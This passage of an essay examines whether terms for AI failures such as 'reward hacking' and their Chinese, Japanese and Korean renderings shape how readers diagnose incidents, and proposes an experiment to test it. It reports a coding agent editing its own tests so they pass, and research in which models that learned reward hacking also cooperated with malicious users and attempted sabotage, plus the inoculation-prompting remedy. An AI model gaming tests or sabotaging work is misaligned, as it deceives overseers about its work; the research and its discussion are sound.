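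Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by their responsibility for various harms, such as a restaurant chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. They also answered questions about losing control of AI, testing it for safety and its effect on society. When Hou and colleagues combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no meaningful difference on every measure except one, which was inconclusive. For language models alone, the results on the user's and the AI system's responsibility were also inconclusive.

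To check that reading could change opinions, Hou and colleagues gave another group articles about the dangers of AI. Afterwards, this group had a less positive view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing, but its rankings of users' and developers' responsibility changed little or not at all. The responsibility questions may therefore not have been sensitive enough to detect an effect of wording.

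These long texts explained how the systems worked, so readers had plenty of information besides the style. A one-line report of a failure gives them much less. Hou and colleagues also tested a general way of writing about AI and did not vary the name of a particular failure.

Metaphors that people choose themselves are weaker evidence that wording affects attitudes. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, 2025) collected over 12,000 responses from people in the United States over a year and identified 20 common metaphors for AI. The metaphors and the impressions that went with them accounted for about a fifth of the variation in people's trust in AI. Someone who calls AI a thief may trust it less because of the metaphor, or may have chosen the metaphor because they already distrusted AI.

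### Experiments in Chinese and Japanese

*Communicating telecom fraud risk in anti-telefraud messages* (Liu and Chen, 2023) tested Chinese readers with warnings that called loan fraud an enemy (敌人, dírén), a virus (病毒, bìngdú) or a problem (问题, wèntí). In the first experiment, 470 people read a message that developed the image at length, with weapons for the enemy or a vaccine for the virus. This imagery had no significant effect on any of the five measures, which included support for government action and willingness to take precautions.

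In the second experiment, 482 people read a much shorter message that was identical except for one word, which was "enemy" for one group and "problem" for the other. Among those with no experience of fraud, personally or through someone close to them, the "enemy" group rated its severity 9.10 out of 11 on average, against 8.41 in the "problem" group. The word still had no effect on support for government action or willingness to take precautions.

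Liu and Chen suggest that the longer message had already made the danger clear, so the metaphor added little. That would fit the idea that how a term is translated matters most when no explanation follows. But one difference among many comparisons is weak support for that conclusion, and the test of whether experience changed the effect was not statistically significant.

Some Chinese metaphors may still affect readers after becoming ordinary words. In a large collection of Chinese texts, Zhang and Yang (2023), in *The landslide's conceptualizing economic decline and its framing effect*, found that more than half of the uses of 滑坡 (huápō, "landslide") were figurative, most of them about economic decline. In their experiment, people judged an economic crisis more severe when the text called it a landslide than when it used literal wording. A common word such as 破解 (pòjiě, "cracking") might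 therefore still affect readers. However, both Chinese studies show changes in how severe people think a problem is, which is different from whether they think an intruder caused it.

Japanese grammar also makes it harder to compare languages. *The Role of Language in Expressing Agentivity in Caused Motion Events* cites studies in which English sentences tended to emphasize the person who did something, while Japanese sentences more often left that person out. *Sensing minimal self in sentences involving the speaker* notes that Japanese can often express this contrast with two verbs from the same root. For example, a Japanese incident report could say エージェントがテストを書き換えた (ējento ga tesuto o kakikaeta, "the agent rewrote the tests") or テストが書き換わっていた (tesuto ga kakikawatte ita, "the tests had changed"). The second sentence leaves open whether someone changed the tests, regardless of which term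 appears in the report's title.

These grammatical habits only partly match how people think. In the memory experiment in *Conceptualisation of event roles in L1 and L2 by Japanese learners*, Japanese speakers remembered people harmed by animals or disasters better than English speakers did, as the researchers expected. But English speakers were no better than Japanese speakers at remembering which animal or disaster had caused the harm, and were worse at remembering people who had done something.

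### Categories that work through forms

A word can also change what an organisation does without changing what anyone believes. In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star argue that classifications have practical effects once people build them into forms, databases and routines. One of their examples is the International Classification of Diseases, which officials use to record causes of death. A doctor may know that a patient's death had a complicated history, but the statistics include only what the categories allow.

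Suppose a bank's incident form requires a choice between "attack" and "equipment failure". An engineer knows that a coding agent edited its own tests, and she knows the term 奖励黑客 (reward hacking). She ticks "attack" because it seems closer. The form goes to the security team, which checks the login records, finds no intruder and closes the case. At the end of the year, the bank counts one more attack and buys better network protection. The agent's reward remains uncorrected, even though nobody misunderstood the incident.

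Zhao uses Bowker and Star's argument to support separate Chinese words for safety and security. Zhao argues that an explanation clears up the ambiguity in only one conversation, while an ambiguous field in a template keeps producing ambiguous records. This claim is easier to check than one about what engineers are able to think, because forms and records can be examined.

Zhao gives no example of a form that sent an incident to the wrong team. Jia and colleagues' risk classification is a near example, because it puts each jailbreak under a single heading, and the remedies for that heading do not include further training. Renaming the heading would not have helped, but adding a second field for contributing faults would have.

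### Why wording in a model's training is a different matter

An experiment at Anthropic changed how a text described reward hacking, and the consequences were large. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a language model information about ways to exploit coding tasks, then trained it on real tasks where those methods earned reward. The model learned to use them. It also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded, including cooperating with malicious users and attempting sabotage, a spread that researchers call emergent misalignment.

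MacDiarmid and colleagues then changed the training prompts to tell the model that reward hacking was acceptable. The model still learned to hack its reward, but it showed much less of the other misbehaviour. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) puts the reduction at 75–90%.

In this technique, called inoculation prompting, developers request or permit the unwanted behaviour in training prompts, then remove that wording when the model is in use. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found in four settings that it reduced how much unwanted behaviour models learned without greatly reducing the skills developers wanted. Tan and colleagues (2025) introduced the method separately in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, and found that adding one instruction to the training data reduced unwanted side effects.

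This is probably because training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make rewarded outputs more likely, and the model needs less adjustment if the prompt already asks for the behaviour. Less of the behaviour then remains once the prompt is removed. Consistent with this, Wichers and colleagues found that the prompts that most strongly produced the unwanted behaviour before training also gave the best protection when used during training.

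An official who reads 奖励黑客 in a report sees the word once and forms an opinion about someone else's system, whereas the researchers measured what the model itself did after many rounds of reward. The new prompts also gave the model permission as well as changing the name. The equivalent in Addison would be to give readers a new fact, that burglary had become legal, rather than a new metaphor.

The technique has limits even for models. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports that the unwanted behaviour can still appear in response to unrelated prompts and that the technique can interfere with behaviour developers want. Developers could test whether calling an exploit 作弊 (zuòbì, "cheating") rather than 奖励破解 (jiǎnglì pòjiě, "reward cracking") in Chinese training prompts affects how far misbehaviour spreads. The results could help them train models, but wouldn't show how Chinese readers understand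 either word.

### Other explanations for the same texts

If a Chinese document uses a word for hacking and recommends defences against attackers, the word may have influenced the recommendation, but the two could also appear together for other reasons.

Many specialists learn about reward hacking from English papers, so a Chinese rendering may mainly label a concept they already understand. This would explain why the Peking University survey can use 奖励破解 without implying an outside attacker. If so, technical surveys are a poor place to look for an effect of the word. Officials and journalists who know only the Chinese term have more reason to rely on its connotations.

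English papers also use the word "hacking", so reading them doesn't remove the suggestion of an intruder. But they also define it, so an experiment needs to separate the effect of knowing the definition from the effect of knowing English.

Professional background could also explain an emphasis on attacks. TC260 is a cybersecurity committee, so it would probably look for attackers whatever the Chinese word was. Promptfoo and Cisco, which write in English, also list reward hacking or something like it as a security problem.

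TC260's framework, however, doesn't fit a simple version of this account, because it classifies one case of models breaking into real systems as a fault in the models. It does this without using any rendering of "reward hacking", so it isn't evidence of how such a rendering affects readers.

How a writer understands a failure may also affect which word they choose. A writer who already sees the failure as a break-in has a reason to choose 黑客, while one who blames the reward may prefer a word for a loophole. Published texts would then show a strong link between words and remedies even if the words influenced no one. Only an experiment that assigns the words at random can rule out this explanation.

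### A study that could separate the explanations

Such a study could give engineers and officials the same short incident report, with a different term for the failure in each version. It could reuse the example of the coding agent that passes all ten tests with only two working functions. Readers would learn that the test files no longer match the originals, but not who changed them.

In China, one version of the report could call the incident 奖励黑客, another 作弊, and a third 钻空子 (zuān kòngzi, "drilling into gaps"), an everyday phrase for exploiting a loophole. A fourth would give it no name. Korean versions could use either 보상 해킹 or 편법 (pyeonbeop, "expedient method"), a dubious way round a rule, and Japanese versions either 報酬ハッキング (hōshū hakkingu, "reward hacking") or 抜け穴 (nukeana, "loophole"). Within each language, the rest of the report, including its grammar, should stay the same. Comparing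 Chinese answers with Japanese ones would mix the effect of the word with the effects of differences in law, training and workplace habits.

Even the unnamed version would not be perfectly neutral. Thibodeau and Boroditsky objected to using "problem" as a neutral substitute for "beast" because the two words also differ in vividness and emotional force. A separate group should therefore rate how serious and how familiar each term sounds. They could also say what they would do about a literal hacker, a cheat or a loophole, as the 28 people did with the beast and the virus. Their answers would test whether each word suggests the culprit that critics think it does.

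The main participants would first explain in their own words what had probably gone wrong, who should deal with it and what that person should do first. They would see a list of causes and remedies only afterwards, because the list could influence their explanations. The people who classify the answers should not know which version each participant had read.

Some remedies would fit more than one understanding of the failure. Running the tests on a clean copy makes sense after a break-in, but also when an agent has cheated or found a loophole. Checking the login records for strangers points much more clearly to an attack. Before collecting any answers, researchers should have specialists in each country sort the remedies, and should publish the coding.

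Half of the participants would also read an extra sentence saying that the agent had changed the files itself, using its ordinary permissions. This would show whether an explanation cancels the effect of the name. Researchers can randomly assign an explanation, unlike years of reading English papers. Separately, half would have to tick either "attack" or "fault" before choosing a remedy, while the rest would go straight to the remedies.

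The participants should include security engineers, machine-learning engineers and officials who handle AI incidents, and should say how often they read technical papers in English. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Result it predicts |
|---|---|
| The word shapes the diagnosis | More people look for an intruder after 奖励黑客 than after 钻空子, especially without the extra sentence |
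| Specialists rely on English papers | The rendering matters to people who don't know the English literature, but hardly at all to those who do |
| Professional background decides | Security engineers suspect attackers more than machine-learning engineers do, under every name |
| Forms direct the response | Having to tick a box changes the remedies people choose, even when their written explanations stay the same |

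Several of these could be true at once. The design could also test Zhao's proposal. One group of reviewers would read that an unauthorised software update is a 安全问题 (ānquán wèntí, "safety or security problem"), and another that it is a 安保问题 (ānbǎo wèntí, "security problem"). Both groups would then list the evidence they would request. If Zhao is right, more of the reviewers who read 安保问题 should ask for an analysis of likely attackers.

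The hardest part would be finding enough people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two proportions, p₁ and p₂, at the usual level of significance, each version needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

participants. A gap as large as the one in the original one-word experiment, 71% against 54%, needs about 125 people per version. The smaller gap in the 2015 experiment, 61.0% against 53.4%, needs about 660. Showing that a gap of that size exists among officials but not among engineers would take roughly 5,300 people, even with only two versions. Researchers could find that many members of the public online, but probably not that many officials who handle AI incidents. A study with 150 officials per version could detect an effect as large as the one reported in 2011, but would probably miss one the size of the 2015 result.
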